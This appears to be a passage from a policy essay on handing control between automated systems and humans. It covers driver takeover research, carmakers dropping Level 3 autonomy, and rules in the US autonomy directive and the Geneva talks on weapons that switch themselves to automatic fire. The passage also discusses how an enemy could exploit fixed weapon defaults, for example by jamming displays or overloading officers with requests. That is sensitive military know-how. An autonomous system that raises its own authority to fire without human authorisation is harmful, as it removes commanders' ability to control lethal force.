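High acceleration here means harsh braking or swerving. Drivers who had been working on the puzzle braked or swerved more harshly with seven seconds than the comparison group did with five, so two extra seconds did not make up for having looked away. In the five-second group, three drivers stopped completely when they didn't need to or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

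By the usual measure, drivers in both automated groups took over within about four seconds, although few looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane was empty, but Gold and colleagues think a car in the blind spot could have led to collisions in both groups.

The groups were small, and the difference in acceleration between the two automated groups was not statistically significant. Drivers in the experiment also had a harder task than they would in a car that met Regulation 157, because that car would have to brake for the wreck on its own.

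Later studies suggest that drivers need most of their time after the first input. Liang and colleagues compared the time budgets recommended in ten studies with the drivers' response times. On average, drivers first acted after 2.65 seconds, and the recommended budgets left them another 6 seconds. In a 2024 experiment, drivers responded in about three seconds whether they had seven seconds or fifteen, but the researchers recommended fifteen.

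A time budget can also be too long, because a driver who sees no hazard may dismiss an early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that the car predict each driver's response time and add a buffer, an approach that still needs testing. Sensors in the wheel and pedals already help predict response time, and eye-tracking cameras look promising. Measures such as heart rate are less proven, as they were for naval officers.

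### Carmakers move back to Level 2

Mercedes-Benz and BMW were the first companies to sell Level 3 cars in Europe, and both are now scaling back the technology. BMW plans to stop offering its system on the 7 Series, according to *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 快科技. Stellantis, which owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, declared a Level 3 system ready in February 2025 but shelved it before putting it on sale. Mercedes has dropped Level 3 from its new US cars because the technology was too limited for real conditions, according to Auto24's *Mercedes-Benz раптово відмовився від просунутого автопілота у нових авто в США*.

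The reported reasons are mostly commercial and legal. Analysts at Mobility Global described similar problems with all Level 3 systems, which work in few places, cost a lot and get little use. Manufacturers also take on part of the driver's responsibility while a Level 3 system is driving, so they have to test far more unusual situations and accept more legal risk.

Mercedes is now expanding Level 2 instead. *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US* (Ashby, 2026) reports that the company's new motorway system will let drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, but they must always be ready to take over. The system is due in Germany at the end of 2026 and across the United States during 2027.

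The retreat is therefore weak evidence about whether handovers are safe. Cars that hand back control have been used so little that crash records can hardly show how often a late handover ends badly, and simulators remain the main source of evidence. Level 2 doesn't solve the problem of attention either. It requires a driver to watch a machine that nearly always works, which Hawley found people do badly.

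### When a weapon asks for a decision

Suppose a ship's gun in automatic mode detects a contact that is moving as fast as a missile but whose identity is uncertain. The gun holds fire and gives the officer on watch 12 seconds to decide, the same time available for a single shot at a supersonic missile in the earlier example. The officer, who has been working on another track, looks up and presses "fire" after three seconds.

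The ship's records would show a prompt human decision, but the experiments with drivers suggest that a person can respond in three seconds without having understood the situation. An experienced officer might well have recognised the contact in that time, and no one could tell from the button press alone which had happened. A short deadline is not the only risk, because Holbrook's participants gave up correct identifications even with unlimited time to look at the image.

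The officer has some advantages over a driver. Officers train for such requests, sit at a console and expect to make decisions, while a Level 3 driver may be holding a tablet. Practice also helped drivers take over faster, although Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time, not how well they drove.

In other respects the officer's job is harder. The officer sees symbols produced by the same machine, while a driver can look up and see the road. A car can also gain time by slowing down, but a ship cannot slow the missile. Requests are also likely to come when the screen is crowded. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.6 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in dense traffic.

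Some of Regulation 157's methods would suit a weapon. On the Stark, a seat sensor like the one the regulation requires could have raised an alarm almost as soon as the Phalanx operator left his post, if it also worked while the gun was in standby. A weapon could also copy the regulation's attention check by accepting an approval only after the officer had opened the contact's height, speed and identity. This would prevent a purely reflexive press, but it would take a second or two, and the officer could still look at the information without taking it in.

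Clearing the screen of other work is harder to copy in a weapon system, because the officer may be dealing with another missile, while a driver loses nothing important when a film stops.

### What should a weapon do if nobody answers?

A safe default is what a machine does when the human it depends on fails to respond. A Level 3 car stops. Stopping carries some risk, because another vehicle may hit a car standing in a motorway lane. Drafters of the new regulation for driverless cars seem to have recognised this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a proposal to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with the more modest "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". Still, stopping is nearly always better for the people in the car and those around it than driving on with nobody able to take over.

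The obvious equivalent for a weapon is to hold fire. For a weapon searching for targets to attack, this is much like stopping a car. The force may lose an opportunity, but nobody dies from the delay unless other troops were relying on the attack. US policy similarly requires a weapon to stop or request operator input in some circumstances.

A ship under attack has no default that is safe for everyone, because holding fire protects the people in a misidentified aircraft but leaves the crew exposed if the contact is a missile. Neither the Stark nor the Hanit fired at the incoming missiles, and 41 sailors died.

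The default also determines what kind of request the weapon makes. If the weapon fires when the operator doesn't respond, the request is a veto window, whatever the wording on the screen. A weapon that pauses for approval and then fires because nobody answered has lowered its autonomy and raised it again, as the evacuation vehicle did. It would therefore be misleading to say that such a weapon "asks its operator."

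The less harmful default depends on what else the contact could be. Under the earlier formula, with its invented numbers, a 50 per cent chance that the contact is a missile would justify firing after an unanswered request if it could otherwise only be a two-seat jet, but not if it could be a full airliner. A captain could therefore set the default for each area and kind of threat in the ship's doctrine, and change it when the ship moves.

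There are also useful things a ship can do without firing at anyone. It can alert a second officer, sound an alarm so that the crew can brace, turn, or launch decoys. The crew of the Coontz took some of these steps long before they had to decide whether to shoot. Regulation 157's rule for planned events suggests how to time them, since the request has to come early enough for the default to work if nobody answers. For the supersonic missile in the earlier example, and assuming that decoys need ten seconds to take effect, the sequence might be:

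- **0 seconds:** The missile comes over the horizon.
- **15 seconds:** The system has classified it. It asks the officer for a decision and alerts a second officer.
- **23 seconds:** If neither has answered, the system launches decoys.
- **27 seconds:** The last useful moment for an interceptor. The system holds fire unless the captain's standing authorisation covers this kind of contact.
- **33 seconds:** The missile reaches the ship.

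The officers have eight seconds before the decoys launch and twelve before the last shot. Launching a decoy unnecessarily is far less serious than launching an interceptor unnecessarily, although the Missouri's chaff may have drawn the Jarrett's fire.

An enemy could exploit any fixed default. If the weapon holds fire when the officers don't respond, the enemy could jam the ship's displays or flood the officers with requests. If it fires without a response, the enemy could keep them busy while an airliner passes, so that the ship shoots it down.

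Regulation 157's last step, which keeps the system off until the driver restarts the engine, would be harder to adopt for a ship's gun. After firing because nobody answered, the gun could return to manual control until a person reset it. This would limit a mistaken default to one engagement, but it would also leave the ship without the gun if the officers were injured and more missiles were coming.

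## What US policy and the Geneva talks say about changes of autonomy

Two sets of rules bear most directly on who may raise a weapon's autonomy. One is a US directive that binds the country's own armed forces. The other comes from Geneva, where the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, have discussed lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) for more than a decade. Neither set of rules distinguishes between operator-invoked and system-invoked shifts. A weapon that switches itself to automatic fire on a commander's earlier order would probably be acceptable under both.

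### Which weapons the US directive covers

The US rules are in Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It replaced an earlier directive with the same number and title, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The 2023 version sorts weapons mainly by who selects the target:

- A **semi-autonomous** weapon, once activated, engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.
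- An **autonomous** weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous** weapon does the same, but its operators can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

A "specific group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a type of aircraft. An Aegis captain who activates a doctrine statement for low, fast objects has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense. By these definitions, Aegis is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon in Auto-Special, but works as a semi-autonomous one in Auto SM, where a sailor must act before each launch.

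Under US policy, a weapon with both manual and autonomous modes needs the same approval as one that is always autonomous, so a manufacturer can't avoid review by delivering it in manual mode. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

Operator-supervised weapons are exempt from this senior review if they defend staffed bases, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in overwhelming numbers. They may select only materiel (equipment, not people). Crewed aircraft presumably count as materiel, since air defences could hardly use the exemption otherwise. The 2023 directive extended the exemption to networked weapons that defend a base or ship from another location, and to weapons that guard uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

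A ship's last defence against missiles, where the case for a system-invoked shift is strongest, can therefore skip the most demanding review. The exemption assumes an operator who can intervene, and a gun that raises its own autonomy because nobody is at the console fits that assumption badly. But the definition concerns how the weapon is designed, so a working stop control would probably satisfy it even if the operator had left the room, as happened on the Stark.

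### Stopping or asking

The directive calls for one kind of system-invoked shift, a downward shift that the weapon has to start. Testing, training and doctrine must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended and, if it can't, will end the engagement or "obtain additional operator input before continuing".

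The 2012 clause was weaker in two ways. It mentioned only the time an engagement takes, not the area or other constraints, and it required the weapon to "seek" operator input rather than obtain it. The second change may just be tidier drafting, but it matters when nobody answers. The evacuation vehicle described earlier carried on when its request for guidance went unanswered. An armed vehicle that did the same would have to stop under the 2023 wording, but its makers could have argued that it met the 2012 wording because it had asked before continuing.

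However, the clause applies only when a weapon is about to exceed what people intended. Suppose a captain has ordered that the ship's gun fire at a certain kind of contact if no officer responds within ten seconds. The captain then intended the gun to fire after ten seconds of silence, so the clause does not require it to stop or prompt the officers again. A standing authorisation can therefore make an action normal operation when it would otherwise have breached the limits.

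### Switching functions on and off

Both versions of the directive require "clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions", but this requirement does not prohibit the weapon from also activating and deactivating functions itself.

The 2023 version of the directive adds that a weapon's controls should make clear which actions the operators must perform and which the system will perform. This is close to a requirement for mode awareness. If Hawley's account of the Patriot shot at the F/A-18 is right, the battalion's tactical director lacked this information. But the directive doesn't specify how prominently or how soon a weapon must indicate that it has changed mode.

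The passage that deals most directly with mode changes is about testing. It refers to a "state transition matrix", which describes how a system can move from one operating state to another. An invented ship's gun might have this one, with each cell showing who can start the change:

| From | To standby | To consent | To automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | | Operator | Nobody |
| Consent | Operator | | Operator |
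| Automatic | Operator | Operator, or the gun after 60 seconds | |

After a weapon's first operational tests, testers must look for new operating states and test them as the Pentagon's testing director requires. A change to the state transition matrix, which sets out how the weapon moves between operating states, may require testing the whole weapon again.

If engineers let the gun switch itself from consent to automatic when more than four missiles are inbound, that may not count as a change to the matrix, even though it is the change that matters most for engagement authority. The directive's definition covers a system's ability to move between states, and this gun could already make that move on an operator's command. The new software would still need testing. The directive would be clearer if it required the matrix to list who or what can start each transition.

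### When the radio link fails

The 2012 version of the directive came close to forbidding semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, such as armed drones, from becoming more autonomous when they lost communications. Such weapons had to be designed so that, if communications failed or deteriorated, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. Designers may be tempted to give a weapon more autonomy when its link is lost, because the operator can no longer approve anything. The 2023 version doesn't contain this rule.

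The omission has a limited effect. A drone designed to choose its own targets when an enemy jams its radio has an autonomous mode, so it doesn't qualify for the exemption for purely semi-autonomous weapons. It needs senior approval unless another exemption applies, such as the one for defence. Even under the 2012 rule, senior officials could approve weapons that fell outside it.

Still, engineers could follow the old rule without asking for an interpretation, whereas officials now have to judge each design. The 2023 directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure, and it requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. But it defines this as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while carrying out the mission, so a designer could argue that a jammed drone should keep fighting.

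### Can a commander authorise the shift in advance?

Nothing in the 2023 directive forbids an upward shift that a commander has authorised beforehand. The commander's freedom has limits, though. Commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing, operator training and approval. They may not modify a semi-autonomous weapon to work as an autonomous one outside the exemptions unless senior officials approve. A captain could therefore order a gun to go to automatic above four missiles only if its makers had built and tested that function. (The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.)

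The directive's general standard requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't specify when. This fits the 2018 US argument about reflexive button-pressing and Deveraux's view that judgment exercised before activation counts. A captain who spends an hour on a standing order may well think harder than an officer who approves eight shots in a minute.

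The weakness of this approach is that it also allows much poorer advance judgment. The directive does not distinguish between a captain's order covering one stretch of sea for one night and a default setting that a manufacturer chose years earlier. Both must be consistent with what the commander and operator intend, but a commander who has never thought about the default has no particular intention about it.

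The 2023 wording may change. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a review within 90 days, and the Senate drafted provisions for the 2027 defence bill. A new text would affect shifts of autonomy most if it changed the exemption for defensive weapons or added a rule on lost communications, which the 2023 wording lacks.

### The mission-parameters clause in Geneva

The Geneva talks came closer to addressing system-invoked shifts directly. From 2024 to 2026, a Group of Governmental Experts worked on "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group decided by consensus, so a single state could block any sentence. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revised the draft after each round.

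One clause in that draft concerns changes that a weapon makes to its own mission. Its paragraph number changed almost every time the text did:

- **18 December 2025 (Box III, 7C).** In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention". The clause specifically includes changes through machine learning during operation.
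- **7 July 2026 (paragraph 36).** The draft final report keeps the clause as one of four measures for human judgement and control. It covers a weapon "while active in an operational context", words that the chair later proposed to delete.
- **1 September (38C).** Delegates discuss a new version, under which a system may not substantially modify its mission parameters unless the modification is "executed or authorized by a human".
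- **3 September (37D).** The chair replaces "substantially" with "material", because he considers the old word unhelpfully ambiguous. He describes the other changes as mainly stylistic.
- **4 September (36D).** The clause is still in the text on the last afternoon, when Türkiye puts its interpretation on record.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) is an automatic transcript of the September debate, so some of the quoted words may be slightly off. The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. But the chair had suggested stopping the clock, and Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September.

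Human Rights Watch reports that Russia, the United States and other states weakened the final text. The text no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The organisation does not list the mission-parameters clause among the losses.

### Is a mode change a change of mission parameters?

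The December text doesn't define "mission parameters". The term probably refers to what states are told to limit in the preceding clause: the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously".

On a narrow reading, the parameters are what the weapon may attack, where and for how long. A ship's gun that moves from consent to automatic still fires at the same kind of missile in the same stretch of sea, so none of these has changed. The clause would then stop a gun from widening its own sector but not from switching itself from consent to automatic.

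The broader reading is more convincing, at least for the December text. A gun that needs approval for every shot can undertake no engagements autonomously, but once it has switched to automatic, it can undertake as many as its ammunition allows. The switch therefore raises the number of engagements, which is one of the limits in the neighbouring clause. This argument became harder to make in September, when the chair proposed deleting the reference to the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked for the reference to be restored, although Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered it.

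If a gun in consent mode were not a LAWS, the clause would begin to apply only after the shift it was supposed to prevent. The chair addressed this on the last day. According to the United Nations transcript, he recorded that the group's working definition depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or main function. A Phalanx that its crew always keeps in manual would therefore still count as a LAWS. He also recorded a difference between a class of targets from which the system picks its own and a specific group of targets that people have chosen. The US directive makes almost exactly the same distinction.

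Suppose, then, that a move to automatic fire is a significant change of mission parameters. The ship in the opening scene could make that move in several ways, and the rules would probably treat them as follows:

| What moves the ship to automatic | US directive of 2023 | December 2025 clause | Clause of 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer switches it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
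| The captain's order from that morning takes effect | Allowed, if the weapon's design and testing cover it | Unclear | Allowed, because a human authorised it |
| The designers' software detects an overloaded officer | Allowed on the same terms | Probably not allowed | Depends on whether the designers' approval is enough |
| The software learns a new trigger during the battle | Not forbidden by name, but very hard to test for | Not allowed | Not allowed without a human's approval |

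The change from "human intervention" to "executed or authorized by a human" matters most for the captain's order. "Intervention" suggests that someone acts at the time, whereas people can authorise a change hours or months ahead. One could also argue that a standing order involves no modification, since "go to automatic above four missiles" was among the mission's parameters from the start. On either argument the order is acceptable, and the clause mainly restrains weapons that make changes nobody foresaw.

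### What "significantly" allows

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report Vol. 14 No. 1* reports that observers were uneasy about the word "significantly" well before the September session. The word implies that a weapon may make insignificant changes by itself, and during an engagement the software will in practice determine which changes are insignificant.

A commander can decide in advance what counts as significant by setting a numerical limit, as the evacuation vehicle's commander did with the 5 per cent limit on detours. Without that limit, the vehicle would have had to determine whether a longer route was significant.

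Percentages work less well for targets, because a small adjustment can have large effects. Suppose a gun may engage anything within 5 miles that flies faster than 250 knots, and its software lowers the minimum to 240 after losing track of a slowing missile. The change is only 4 per cent, and it does no harm over an empty sea. But if friendly jets pass the ship at 245 knots on their way to a carrier, the gun may now engage them. A sensible test would be whether a change lets the weapon fire at something it previously could not, or fire without an approval it previously needed. By that test, a move from consent to automatic is always significant.

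Replacing "substantially" with "material" doesn't supply such a test. Lawyers may find "material" more familiar, but an engineer still has to turn it into a rule that software can follow.

### The governments that objected

The United States told the meeting on 1 September that it still found the clause "problematic from both a practical and legal perspective". It didn't elaborate that afternoon, but its other proposals suggest its reasoning. It regarded three measures as always necessary under the law of war: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit harm to civilians. Human approval of changes to the mission was not among them. It also proposed measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, but only "to the extent feasible".

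Israel's delegate objected that a system might lawfully update itself without anyone being involved at the time, within legal and technical limits that people had set beforehand. Israel wanted to forbid only modifications that would violate international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

The proposed clause would add nothing, because unlawful attacks are already prohibited, although it does fit the whole text's purpose of preventing them. It would also leave the machine, or whoever programmed it, to determine in advance whether a change was lawful. A rule about *who* makes a change is useful because inspectors can check compliance without settling that harder question.

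China worried that the clause would amount to constant human control because, in its reading, nobody could change a weapon's parameters after activating it. It thought this left no room for "reliable authorization" by humans. The objection is hard to reconcile with the version under discussion, which allowed any change that a human authorised.

Türkiye accepted the clause but recorded a permissive interpretation, under which the clause does not rule out autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". Self-protection is the usual reason for wanting a weapon to switch itself to automatic fire, so Türkiye's statement is the clearest sign in these talks that at least one government would regard a pre-authorised upward shift in autonomy as permissible. The statement does not bind other governments, but no delegation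 objected when the chair invited further comments.

### Air defence and the duty to reconsider

Singapore cited air defence in objecting to an Irish proposal for a neighbouring paragraph, which would require that people be able to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said that incoming threats may leave only seconds, in which a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return after which people can no longer call off an attack. It also noted that an autonomous weapon's own software may be able to abort later than any human could, which is an argument for system-invoked *downward* shifts.

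Norway gave the best answer to Singapore. It argued that if the law requires a commander to make a judgment at a certain point, the commander must be able to apply it to the weapon then. It did not read the Irish wording as a demand for constant control. Norway also objected to any wording under which a decision before activation would always be enough, because the law of war requires constant care to spare civilians, so commanders must reconsider when circumstances change.

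This seriously limits standing authorisations. Suppose a captain orders at 8 a.m. that the ship should switch to automatic mode if it faces more than four missiles, and at noon learns that airliners are using a new route overhead. On Norway's view, the captain's morning judgment is no longer enough, and the captain must be able to cancel or narrow the order. Singapore's point about seconds doesn't affect this, because the captain has had since noon to act.

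Norway also supported limiting how many engagements a weapon may make before somebody has to authorise it again. Of the national positions in the September debate, this comes closest to a rule on how long a raised level of autonomy may last. It would work much like the cap on automatic shots discussed earlier. With a limit of four engagements, a crew under attack by eight missiles would have to renew the authorisation halfway through.

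### Those who wanted a firmer clause

In Human Rights Watch's 1 September statement to the meeting, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep assurances that "only a human can change the system's target and mission parameters". Her summary is stricter than the drafts because it omits their qualifiers, "significantly" and "substantially". Taken literally, it would forbid a weapon from narrowing its own sector when an airliner appeared, unless someone had authorised that change. A rule limited to changes that *expand* what a weapon may do would avoid this.

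The ICRC, which promotes the law of war, took a more flexible view of control, telling the meeting that the law doesn't necessarily require direct human control over a weapon but does require people to control its effects in a particular attack. But it insisted that the measures in the text were a minimum and not optional for states. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had already called for keeping the July draft's level of detail.

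The ICRC also wanted two limits that the draft lacked: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and a rule that the rest may target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships. A gun that fires only at incoming missiles would satisfy both, so the ICRC's position is compatible with the narrow, purely defensive automatic fire for which Auto GCAS is the best precedent, provided that people can still anticipate and limit where the bullets go.

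Belgium pointed out that the September wording required authorisation by "a human", which could mean any human, and suggested adding that the person must be operating the system. Without that addition, a weapon might propose a change to an employee of its manufacturer, who would approve it from an office. For system-invoked shifts, this gap matters more than the choice between "substantially" and "material".

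Its amendment would keep the decision with someone who knows the situation, but it might exclude too many people. A captain who wrote the ship's doctrine is not obviously "operating" the gun when the order takes effect. A better version might require authorisation from someone in the chain of command for that operation, which would cover the captain and exclude the manufacturer.

### Are the measures obligations?

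Delegations disagreed about whether the measures should be mandatory as much as about the wording. Israel regarded the list as practical tools for use where appropriate, and said that South Korea and the United States saw it similarly. Canada did not consider the measures cumulative obligations. Australia said it could not support wording that required them in all circumstances. Pakistan and Belgium wanted them to be mandatory. Norway called the chair's introductory sentence "quite clever" because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional.

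That ambiguity helped the group reach consensus, but it leaves the mission-parameters clause with little force. A government could accept the report and still field a weapon that raises its own autonomy, by arguing that other measures were enough in the circumstances. Türkiye also stated that the report creates no new legal obligations and should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting a week later and called the result "monumental", according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Austria was less satisfied, saying that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some of them fundamental, but it still wanted the text to serve as the basis for treaty negotiations. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought each state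 should decide how to exercise human control.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva in November to decide what to do with the report. By Human Rights Watch's count, 76 states then supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 of the convention's parties. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but the conference also worked by consensus, so a majority was not enough to open negotiations.

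States at the Geneva talks decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", with no settled content or legal status, rather than negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports from Geneva in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to opposition from both the United States and Russia.

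The expert group will continue drafting until 2028, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. The group will also recommend whether the resulting document should be legally binding. Løvold expects that a later meeting could delay any binding protocol again. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, called the outcome "an empty agreement".

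The group could use two more years of drafting to improve the mission-parameters clause by defining the term, naming who may authorise a change, and treating expansions of a weapon's authority differently from reductions. The United States, Israel and China could equally use the time to weaken or remove it. In the meantime, each government decides under its own policy and the existing law of war whether its weapons may switch themselves to automatic fire.
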